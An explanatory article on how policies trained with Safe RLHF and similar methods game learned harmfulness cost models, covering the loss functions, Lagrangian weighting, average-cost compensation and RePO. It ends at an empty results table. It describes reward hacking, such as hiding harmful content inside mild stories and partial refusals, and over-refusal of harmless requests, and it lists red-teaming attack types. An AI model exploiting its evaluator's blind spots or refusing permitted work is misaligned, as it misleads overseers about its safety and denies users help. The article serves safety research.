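# How Language Models Game Learned Harmfulness Cost Models

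## What a harmfulness cost model is and how it can be gamed

A harmfulness cost model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number estimating how harmful the answer is. Developers use these models to train chatbots, rewarding answers that people find helpful while keeping the chatbot's average harm score below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of this method that much later work builds on.

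The cost score is an estimate from a network trained on a large but finite set of human judgements, so it will be wrong about some answers. It also measures only harm. These limits matter little when someone only reads the scores, but they matter a good deal once training starts to push the scores down, because training will lower them in any way it can.

### Learning from comparisons

The cost model grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a general method for training language models on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, a model built to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which gave them a starting model. For a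 further set of prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each recording which of two answers a person preferred.

Having people rank every answer for the rest of training would cost far too much, so the researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r for how good the answer is. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to people's choices:

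P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A reward model can therefore rank answers, but it has no natural point at which an answer becomes acceptable. This hardly matters for helpfulness, but it matters for harm because a limit has to be measured from a fixed zero.

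The comparisons themselves are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted the choices of the others with about 70% accuracy, which is respectable but still means they were wrong about 30% of the time.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats for thousands of prompts, and no one reads the answers.

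Here a difficulty arises. The reward model learned from answers of the kind the starting model writes, and its scores for very different text are guesswork. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty on it is about 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the divergence grows large when the policy often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever have written. *Learning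 to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one stock answer, and it keeps the answers close to what the reward model saw in training.

Developers choose the strength of the penalty, β, and their choices have varied widely. Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 at the AI company Anthropic and thought that even this might be unnecessary. The two values are only roughly comparable, because the effect of a given β depends on how the rewards are scaled. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of quality, so it slows real improvement as much as it slows movement toward the reward model's mistakes. If the penalty is weak enough, a learned score can keep rising while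 the answers get worse, which the literature calls overoptimization.

### Why harm got a model of its own

A single score for "the better answer" is hard to define when users ask for dangerous things, because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in training, even when a user wanted something potentially harmful, then asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues collected two separate sets of comparisons. For one, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. A model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, a clear sign that the two goals conflict. Bai and colleagues still combined both sets into one score for training.

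An example from Dai and colleagues shows what is lost when helpfulness and harmlessness are combined into one judgement. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete, well organised and does what the user asked. There is no good way to say which is better overall, so a labeller who has to choose must privately decide how much harm a unit of helpfulness is worth. Judging the two qualities separately is easy, because the full answer is more helpful and the refusal is less harmful.

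Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Agreement was 61.65% for a single overall preference, 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness. When the researchers spot-checked the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and less than 80% of the overall ones. The gains in agreement are modest, and because crowdworkers agreed on harmlessness only about two-thirds of the time, the cost model learns from labels that a second person would often have reversed.

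*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a large dataset of this kind, with safety labels for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs and 361,903 pairs of expert comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF follows its labelling scheme, in which an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse.

From the helpfulness rankings Dai and colleagues trained a reward model, and from the harmlessness rankings a cost model. The cost model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with "more harmful" in the place of "preferred". The safe and unsafe labels supply the missing zero: a score above zero means harmful, and a score below zero means harmless. Training then becomes a problem with a constraint, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes in one line. In words and symbols:

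maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · (KL divergence), subject to: the average of c(x, y) ≤ τ

Here c is the cost model's score and τ is the cost threshold, the highest average cost that the developers will accept. The Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight on cost that enforces this limit. It rises when the policy's average cost is above τ and falls when the average is below τ.

In the serial killer example, the full answer gets a high reward and a high cost, and the refusal gets a low reward and a low cost. Bai and colleagues describe a reply better than either, which explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. They call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". The hope behind the two-model design is that the reward and the cost together will push the policy toward answers like that.

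### Guard models and judges in the same role

Training a cost model takes a lot of labelling, and many developers now use an existing model instead. They use either a guard model, which is a classifier built to label prompts or answers safe or unsafe, or a general language model. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two open models of seven to eight billion parameters in this way. They asked Jev, a commercial judge, whether an answer to a harmful prompt meaningfully helps to cause harm, and rewarded the policy with one minus the probability of "yes". Scoring 4,324 stored test items again with a new version of Jev cost them only 14 US cents. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the policy as its own judge. It compares the probabilities that the policy gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe" under prompts for ten kinds of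 harm. An unsafe answer loses a point, a safe one earns 1.25, and a safe answer that is also friendly and constructive earns 2.5.

These set-ups often drop the constraint and put safety straight into the reward. This changes little here, because one minus a guard model's probability of harm is a cost with its sign reversed, and it is still just as much an estimate. However, the policy now trains on the guard model's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that a reward from an AI judge approximates another model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots.

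### Two ways to lower the score

A policy games a cost model when it lowers the learned cost without lowering real harm, or when it lowers the cost but worsens something the cost doesn't measure. This definition is slightly broader than one that Wang and colleagues cite, which counts reward hacking only when the true objective gets strictly worse. Here, a policy whose harm score halves while it becomes no safer has also gamed the score, because its developers will wrongly conclude from their training curves that it is safer.

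The two halves of the definition describe different failures. The first, misjudged harm, occurs when the cost model is wrong about an answer. Lee and colleagues checked Jev against human labels before any training and found that it passed 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never flagged a harmless answer as harmful at that level of confidence. These errors might be tolerable in a filter, but a model trained against Jev could learn to exploit them, since about one harmful answer in nine already earns a nearly perfect score.

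A cost model can also rate harmless answers as harmful. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the original Safe RLHF cost model heavily penalises answers that contain alarming terms, whatever the context, and its scores can differ widely from expert judgement. One of the test prompts comes from a writer whose book includes a jailbreak scene. The comparison is not independent, because the paper proposes its own cost model. A policy trained against such a cost model can lower its score by avoiding certain words or refusing to help novelists, without reducing actual harm.

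The other failure is that the cost model does not measure usefulness. If a user asks a harmless question and the policy refuses, the cost model correctly gives the refusal a very low score, because it harms nobody in the sense the labellers had in mind. But the score does not reflect that the user got no answer. In Safe RLHF, the reward model is meant to measure helpfulness, but its weight relative to cost depends on λ and falls when the cost limit is exceeded. If a guard model supplies the whole reward, usefulness does not count at all. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes such a run, in which the policy reached near-perfect safety through an extremely high refusal rate.

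The two failures can produce the same refusal, so a refusal alone doesn't show which one occurred. Lambert recalls a common test of early chat models in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task, and the model declines to help anyone harm a process "or any other living being". A learned score may have misjudged the harm by treating the word "kill" as a sign of violence. Or the score may have rated a correct answer as harmless and a refusal as even more harmless, with nothing in training to offset the difference. Lambert also warns against blaming the training method alone, since the system prompt and the developers' data guidelines also shape such behaviour.

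A more accurate cost model would prevent the first kind of Linux refusal but not the second, where the cost model was already accurate. Adding a term for usefulness helps with unnecessary refusals, but it will not catch a harmful answer that the judge rates as safe. Some recent designs address unnecessary refusals from the start. *DACE* (2026), which uses the guard model Qwen3Guard as its judge during training, gives the judge a different prompt for harmless requests, focused on helpfulness, so that an unnecessary refusal loses points instead of earning them.

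### Why gaming needs no intent

A policy can game a judge without a plan. It doesn't need to represent the judge, aim for a high score or detect the judge's mistakes. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts at every step for 300 steps, or 76,800 answers in all. Suppose all eight answers to one dangerous prompt are harmful, and the judge recognises seven but misses the eighth because the harmful part sits inside a mild-sounding story. The seven score close to zero and the eighth scores close to one. The algorithm compares scores within the group, so it makes answers like the eighth more likely. After enough rounds, the policy writes mild-sounding stories with harmful parts.

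Bai and colleagues pointed out early on that reinforcement learning maximises the score, so any weakness in the model that produces the score may raise the policy's reward without improving its behaviour in human eyes. They saw this happen with refusals too. Some of their earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They explain that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score and takes little skill beyond recognising harmful requests, whereas being helpful is hard.

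Wang and colleagues argue that a capable policy that repeatedly takes shortcuts can come to treat its evaluator as an object separate from the task, and that this can grow into deliberate deception. If they are right, such intent would make the problem worse. But even a policy that has no representation of the cost model will drift towards the cost model's errors and omissions, so evidence that a model is not scheming does not show that its harm scores are accurate.

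## How Safe RLHF trains the cost model and enforces its limit

This section describes Safe RLHF in detail because many later methods borrow its cost loss or its way of enforcing a limit, and some researchers still use its cost models to train and score new models. Safe RLHF dates from October 2023, and the models it produced are small and weak by the standards of 2026.

Dai and colleagues, a team at Peking University, began with Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions by imitating about 52,000 examples. They chose it partly because it gave harmful answers often enough to be useful, alongside harmless answers to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected answers from the latest policy, had people label them, trained a reward model and a cost model on the labels, and trained the policy against both. They called the resulting policies Beaver-v1,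 Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

### What the labellers judged

The policy generated three to six different answers to each prompt. A labeller first marked each answer safe or unsafe under the 14 harm categories. The label applies to the question and answer together, so a dangerous question followed by a refusal counts as safe. Most categories cover obvious harms, such as violence, theft, privacy violations and self-harm, but others are much broader. One covers discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies, and another covers nonviolent unethical behaviour, such as lying, so a cost model trained on these labels learns a fairly strict idea of harm.

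The labeller then ranked the answers in pairs, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness rankings add information to the safety labels, since one unsafe answer can be much worse than another.

Dai and colleagues found in early discussions that labellers struggled to rank helpfulness while ignoring harm, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. The firm that supplied the labellers tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers.

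### How labels become a score

The cost model starts as LLaMA-7B, the same pretrained model that underlies Alpaca. The researchers removed its last layer, which predicts words, and put in a new one that outputs a single number. They then trained it to minimise this loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ( c(y_w) − c(y_l) ) − log σ( s_w · c(y_w) ) − log σ( s_l · c(y_l) )

Here y_w is the more harmful answer in the pair, y_l is the less harmful one, and c is the cost model's score. The sign s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for an answer labelled harmless. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

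The first term, the pairwise term, is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two are classification terms, which are small when harmful answers have positive costs and harmless answers have negative ones.

Suppose both answers in a pair are harmful and the cost model scores them 3 and 1. The pairwise term is 0.13, and the classification terms are 0.05 and 0.31. Subtracting 4 from both scores makes them −1 and −3. The gap is still 2, so the pairwise term stays at 0.13. The classification terms rise to 1.31 and 3.05 because the negative scores classify both harmful answers as safe. The pairwise term therefore fixes the order of the answers, but the classification terms are needed to fix the position of zero.

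These look like two different kinds of loss, but they share one formula. Dai and colleagues imagine an extra answer to each prompt, y₀, which lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that an answer y is more harmful than y₀ is:

P(y more harmful than y₀) = σ( c(y) − c(y₀) ) = σ( c(y) )

This is what the classification term uses for an answer labelled harmful. Labelling an answer harmful or harmless amounts to ranking it above or below y₀, respectively. Nobody has to write y₀ or know what it would contain, because only its cost enters the formula.

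To test whether the classification terms were needed, the researchers trained an ordinary preference model on the first-round harmlessness rankings. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than chance. The scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. With the classification terms, the first-round cost model reached 74.47% on rankings and 95.62% on safety labels, so the extra labels also improved the ranking.

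The researchers also tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost. The resulting policy was much less harmless than the one trained with Safe RLHF. They argue that the rankings give training a direction, while the labels only supply the threshold.

This loss sets no lower limit on a harmless answer's score. Moving the score from −3 to −10 still lowers the loss slightly, so scores can fall far below zero. In the usage example for the released first-round model, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the reply "Hello! How can I help you today?" has a cost of −10.75. Under the formula above, that score implies a chance of about 1 in 47,000 that the greeting is more harmful than a borderline answer. In the second and third rounds, the researchers added a small penalty on the square of the score, which discourages extreme values without capping them.

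### From a limit to a weight

Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues write the problem this way first, then set it aside because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee something about every possible answer. They limit the average instead:

maximise J_R = average of r(x, y), subject to: J_C = average of c(x, y) + d ≤ 0

The number d is a safety margin, and the cost threshold τ is −d. If d is 3, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. In their conference slides, the researchers describe d as a way to overshoot the constraint. Some margin is needed because the average can be zero even when many answers are harmful, as long as very safe ones balance them.

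The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a weight that can change:

minimise over the policy, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −J_R + λ · J_C

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The policy update holds λ fixed and adjusts the policy's weights to increase r − λc, the reward minus the weighted cost. The λ update then raises λ if J_C is positive and lowers it if J_C is negative.

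The researchers divide the policy's loss by 1 + λ, which gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 1 the two count equally, and when λ is 4 the cost has 80% of the weight. The division stops a large λ from producing enormous training steps, but it also means that when the policy exceeds the cost limit and λ rises, the weight on helpfulness falls directly.

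The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model. Safe RLHF includes this penalty in both the reward and the cost, and after the division its weight stays at β as λ changes. However, the starting model changes between rounds. In the second round, the penalty measures distance from Beaver-v1 instead of Alpaca-7B, so nothing directly limits how far the policy moves over all three rounds.

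The rule for updating λ is:

ln λ' = ln λ + α · λ · J_C

Here λ' is the new value and α is a learning rate. The researchers estimate J_C from a moving average of recent cost scores. Updating ln λ keeps λ above zero however long the policy stays within its limit. The extra λ on the right appears because the derivative of λ · J_C with respect to ln λ is λ · J_C.

Suppose λ = 1, α = 0.04, and the average cost is 2 points over the limit, so J_C = +2. Then ln λ' = 0 + 0.04 · 1 · 2 = 0.08, and λ' is about 1.083, so the cost now counts about 8% more. If the average is instead 2 points under the limit, ln λ' = −0.08 and λ' is about 0.923. An update with J_C = +2 followed by one with J_C = −2 leaves λ at about 0.993, slightly below where it began, because the second update starts from a larger λ.

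The size of each step depends on λ itself. The same 2-point violation raises λ by 49% in one update when λ is 5 and cost already dominates, but by only 0.8% when λ is 0.1. If λ has decayed because a policy has been well within its limit for a long time, the policy could therefore drift over the limit for a while before λ recovers.

Because of the margin, the language model can violate the constraint even when its typical answer scores as harmless. With a threshold of −3, for example, J_C = +2 means that the average cost is −1, and λ would still rise.

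### Results of the three rounds

Dai and colleagues tightened the threshold after the first round and made λ react four times as fast. The table gives their settings, the test accuracy of each round's cost model and the mix of newly labelled pairs.

| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
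| Cost model, ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, safety classification accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Labelled pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with two unsafe answers | 44% | 21% | 6% |

In the main result, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to a set of evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. This is the paper's best evidence that the method worked, because the labels do not depend on the cost model.

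Head-to-head comparisons gave similar results. The researchers converted them into Elo ratings, a system used in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. With human judges, Beaver-v3 gained 238 points over Alpaca-7B on harmlessness and 364 on helpfulness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons. With the language model GPT-4 as judge, the gains were 268 and 245 points. The policy became both safer and more helpful, at least on these prompts. The researchers say it was already safe enough by the third round that training mostly held harmlessness steady, and their plots show the answers moving towards higher reward.

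The cost model's classification accuracy fell by 11 percentage points between the first and second rounds. The researchers do not explain the drop, but the second-round answers may have been harder to judge. They came from Beaver-v1, which had already been trained to avoid what the first cost model classified as harmful, so the remaining harm would tend to be less obvious. The changing mix of safe and unsafe answers could also have affected the accuracy.

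By the third round, about 89% of the answers in the labelled pairs were safe. On such data, a rule that called every answer safe would be right about 89% of the time, while the cost model's accuracy was 85.88%. The test set may have had a different mix, so this does not show that the cost model was useless. But a policy can exploit the cost model only when it scores harmful answers as safe, an error called false acceptance. Dai and colleagues do not separate this error from harmless answers scored as harmful, so we cannot tell how common it was.

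The 95.62% figure measures how well the first cost model judged answers from Alpaca-7B, before any policy was trained against it. Safe RLHF gives no matching figure for answers from Beaver-v1, the policy trained to lower that model's scores.

### Does the moving weight help?

Dai and colleagues tested a simpler method that keeps the weight on cost fixed. They trained policies on r − ν · c with seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

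Weights of 5 and above over-optimised harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the researchers still judged them inferior to Safe RLHF.

This is reasonable evidence that a moving weight is useful, but Dai and colleagues tried no fixed weight between 2 and 5, so they may have missed a better constant. In well-behaved problems, the best policy under a cost limit is also the best policy for one particular fixed weight, so a moving λ has no special advantage once it has settled. It helps by finding that weight without a search, and perhaps by applying different weights along the way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* illustrates why the right weight matters in a setting with no training, where a program picks the best of several answers by r − λc. Values of λ below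 the calibrated one broke the cost limit, and values above it met the limit but gave up helpfulness unnecessarily.

The method still relies on human judgement to balance helpfulness against harm. The Safe RLHF researchers had to choose the threshold, the starting λ and α, and they changed all three between the first and second rounds. A threshold is more natural to choose than a weight such as "multiply cost by 2", because it sets how safe the average answer must be. But it does so only if the cost scores track harm, and if they don't, λ enforces the wrong limit.

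### Stopping early and labelling again

Dai and colleagues warn in an appendix that continued training against the same reward and cost models can easily lead to reward hacking, because each model predicts well only over a certain range of answers. They had two defences against this, both separate from the Lagrangian method.

One safeguard against overoptimization was to stop training in time. The researchers compared versions of the policy from different points in the same run to find one that had trained enough but not too much. People judged the versions' answers to a small set of test prompts, and a "unified" reward and cost model, trained on a balanced sample from all three rounds, also scored them. Only the promising versions went on to the full evaluation. So some of the protection against overoptimization in the published results came from people rejecting bad versions rather than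 from λ.

The researchers did not train any policy against the unified models. The labels arrived one round at a time, and they needed each intermediate policy so they could attack it and collect new prompts. The unified cost model was therefore somewhat separate from training, although it learned from the same labellers. It matched 85.83% of safety labels and 70.44% of harmlessness rankings.

The other defence was to refresh the cost model. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers red-teamed the latest policy, meaning they tried to provoke it into harmful answers, and added the prompts that worked, 464 in the second round and 636 in the third. Without these new attacks, the labellers would have seen fewer and fewer failures, because the number of safety prompts from public datasets that the policy still handled badly fell from 3,491 in the first round to 942 in the third.

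The team then collected answers from the latest policy and had people label them. Suppose the first cost model missed a certain kind of harmful answer. Beaver-v1 would drift towards such answers during training, some would appear in the next batch, and the labellers would mark them unsafe. The second cost model would then learn from these labels. This can only work if the prompts elicit such answers and the labellers recognise them as harmful.

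Dai and colleagues sort the successful attacks into four types. In one, which they call partial harmfulness, the policy refuses and complies in the same answer. When they asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, it refused at the beginning and end of its answer but discussed suitable weapons in between. They regard this as an intermediate stage on the way to being both helpful and harmless. One might also expect such answers from a policy that can earn reward with one part of an answer and lower its cost with another. They do not give the answer's cost score, so it is unclear whether the first cost model scored it as harmful.

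The other three types exploit the policy's tendency to follow instructions. Some prompts give it a role to play, some ask for the good side of something bad, and some specify the form of the answer. In one case, Beaver-v1 wrote a Python function to judge government officials by their race.

Beaver-v3 refuses in every example the researchers print, but not every refusal is an obvious improvement. When asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 lists some, which the researchers count as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 declines and explains why education should be open to everyone, though a student preparing for a debate might ask the same question. New labels bring the cost model back closer to the labellers' view of harm, so if that view is too strict, relabelling will reinforce it.

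Refreshing the cost model was also slow. Each round took about two weeks of labelling and a week of quality control, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training. The labels cost about 70,000 US dollars in total. The cost model stayed fixed during training, so the policy could exploit any mistake in it until the next batch of labels arrived.

### What the evaluation left out

The fall to 2.45% does not show whether the cost model detected the remaining harmful answers. If their costs were above zero, the cost model classified them as harmful, but the limit allowed them because it applied only to the average cost. If their costs were below zero, training had shifted the remaining harm to answers that the cost model misclassified as safe. A stricter limit would help in the first case but do little in the second, where only a better cost model would help.

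Dai and colleagues plotted the unified cost model's scores on the evaluation prompts and charted how many answers people had flagged as harmful. But they present the two results separately, and neither the main text nor the appendices of the ICLR version compares them. The team released its evaluation data, so others could still attempt the comparison, though they might have to label the answers again.

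The paper also doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless requests, and it describes no test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the red-teaming prompts. The researchers were well aware of over-refusal, since their slides label the refusal in their main example "Safe but Helpless".

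The policy is unlikely to have learned to refuse everything. More than a quarter of the training prompts in each round had nothing to do with safety, so blanket refusal would have lost a lot of reward, and human judges also gave the policy higher helpfulness ratings. But a policy can give good health tips and still refuse harmless requests from a novelist or a toxicologist. *OR-Bench* (2024), a later benchmark of over-refusal, found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often models refuse harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones. A very low rate of harmful answers could therefore come from either a well-judged policy or an overcautious one.

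### Who still uses the cost models

The Beaver policies are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the data and the cost models. The team released both the first-round cost model and the unified one, PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-unified-cost*, and researchers have since used them for several purposes.

Some papers use learned cost models during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) presents a method that trains a policy directly on preference data, which saves memory because it needs no separate reward or cost model. One version of the method still uses the unified cost model to measure the policy's average cost and adjust λ.

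Other researchers use the Beaver models in place of people. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) simulates 256 human evaluators by adding noise to the Beaver reward and cost scores, then uses those same scores to evaluate the result. The trained policy stayed within its cost limit throughout, and its helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. This is a fair test of whether the algorithm keeps to a limit, but it cannot reveal harm that the cost model misses, because the same model defines harm in both training and evaluation. The policy also had only eight trainable parameters, which left little room for training to find such errors.

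Researchers have used the Safe RLHF data more widely than the models. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) includes the Safe RLHF dataset among its sources, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* evaluates on the test set of the related BeaverTails collection. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) test a training algorithm by fine-tuning Pythia-70m on PKU-SafeRLHF-10k, a release of the Safe RLHF data. Pythia-70m is about a hundredth of the size of the Beaver policies.

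A learned cost model is riskiest when used to measure safety. When Du and colleagues scored several methods with the first-round reward and cost models, Beaver-v3 scored better than their own policies on the Safe RLHF test set. But Beaver-v3 descends from Beaver-v1, which was trained against the first-round models, so some of its lead may reflect a lasting fit to those models. Du and colleagues' λ-adjusting version has a milder form of the same problem, since the cost model that adjusts λ and the one that scores the result share some training labels.

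*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) scores answers with the unified reward and cost models, and also has a much newer language model, GPT-5.1, compare them using the original Safe RLHF instructions. This is a sensible precaution, because a policy that had only learned to get good scores from the Beaver cost model would be less likely to do well on both evaluations.

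## How an average cost limit lets very safe answers pay for harmful ones

Dai and colleagues limited the policy's average cost instead of requiring every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Du and colleagues also call the stricter problem hard to solve with neural networks. The average limit is still common in 2026. Liu and colleagues describe it as the standard objective, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calibrates λ to meet it.

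A policy can meet a limit on average cost while giving many harmful answers, because very safe answers offset them. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers have a cost of −6 and the other 20% are harmful, with a cost of +8. The average is 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 8 = −3.2, which meets the threshold of −3 that Dai and colleagues used for Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Since the policy is within its limit, λ falls and training puts more weight on helpfulness.

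The average covers all the prompts, so safe answers can offset harmful ones on unrelated topics. Low scores on cooking questions, for example, can offset high scores on questions about weapons. With a threshold of −3, a greeting scored −10.75 and a harmful answer scored +4.75 meet the limit together because their average is −3.

### Why the scale of the score matters

If the safe answers average −s and the harmful ones average +h, the largest share of harmful answers that the limit allows is:

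p = (s + τ) / (s + h)

In the example, s is 6, h is 8 and τ is −3, so p is about 21%. If training lowers the cost of the safe answers to −12 and leaves the harmful answers unchanged, p rises to 45%.

An answer with a cost of −12 is hardly any safer than one at −6, since both are harmless for practical purposes. Under the formula behind the cost model, the chance that an answer is more harmful than a borderline one is about 1 in 400 at −6 and about 1 in 163,000 at −12. But moving from −6 to −12 lowers the total cost by 6 points, as much as moving from +3 to −3, which cuts that chance from 95% to 5%.

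The cost model also lets training keep lowering the cost of answers that are already harmless. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out, a model that learns from pairs has to assign a higher cost to the less safe of two answers even when both are harmless, so there is usually another answer with a slightly lower cost.

A score between 0 and 1 would leave much less room for very safe answers to offset harmful ones. If the cost were the probability of harm, the example's average would be about 0.20, and making the safe answers even safer could not noticeably lower it.

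The harm that remains is also not random. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, give a formula for the best policy at a fixed λ:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β )

The choice between two answers to the same prompt depends only on their differences in reward and cost and on how likely the starting model was to write each one, so a cost of zero has no special role. In the experiment, λ settled at around 0.4. With that λ, a harmful answer with a cost of +8 scores higher on r − λc than a safe one with a cost of −6 if its reward is more than 5.6 points higher. Harmful answers therefore tend to survive where they bring the most reward, such as on requests where they seem far more helpful than a refusal.

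They scored their policies on 2,000 prompts, with five answers to each. The policy they judged best had an average cost of −0.58 ± 16.70, which meets their limit of 0. If the scores followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, about 49% of them would be above zero. Real cost scores may not follow a bell curve, but we can infer very little about how many answers are harmful from an average this close to the limit with a spread this wide. They blame the spread partly on the large range of possible scores and partly on an objective that focuses on the average.

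### Compensation in trained models

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this effect "safety compensation". In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and +5, so their average satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

They also looked for this effect during training. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, five times on each, using both Safe RLHF and their own method. They chose one set so that Alpaca's average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its answers had costs above zero. Safe RLHF did not make the policy any safer on this set. In the last steps of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 still had costs above zero, compared with a few under their method.

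Researchers have observed very safe answers compensating for harmful ones, at least as measured by the Beaver cost model, which they used both to train these policies and to count their unsafe answers.

An average limit allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones, but not every policy trained under one does this to the same extent. People flagged only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers as harmful after three rounds of training with new labels and a stricter threshold. The amount of offsetting will depend on the prompts, the threshold and how much higher the reward model scores harmful answers than safe ones.

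### Counting only the positive part

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, replaces each cost with its positive part, max(c, 0). Harmful answers keep their costs and safe answers count as zero:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · (KL divergence), subject to: the average of max(c(x, y), 0) = 0

In the example, the average becomes 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 = +1.6, which violates the limit. Lowering the cost of the safe answers from −6 to −12 doesn't change it. Since no term can be negative, the average is zero only when every answer has a cost of zero or less, which is the strict rule that Safe RLHF started with.

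In practice, RePO splits each batch in two. Answers with costs of zero or less train the policy on reward alone. The rest train it on reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ. The weight then changes as follows:

λ' = min( λ + α · (average of max(c, 0)), λ_max )

This λ can rise but never fall, and Peng and colleagues stress that it is not a Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory of multipliers requires a policy that stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible here because the average of the positive parts can't go below zero. Peng and colleagues cap λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B to keep it from growing out of control. With a cap, a harmful answer can still score higher than a safe one if its reward is high enough, so training only approximates the strict rule.

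The table shows their results. The Beaver cost model scored answers to the Safe RLHF test prompts, while GPT-4o judged answers to prompts mostly from other datasets.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
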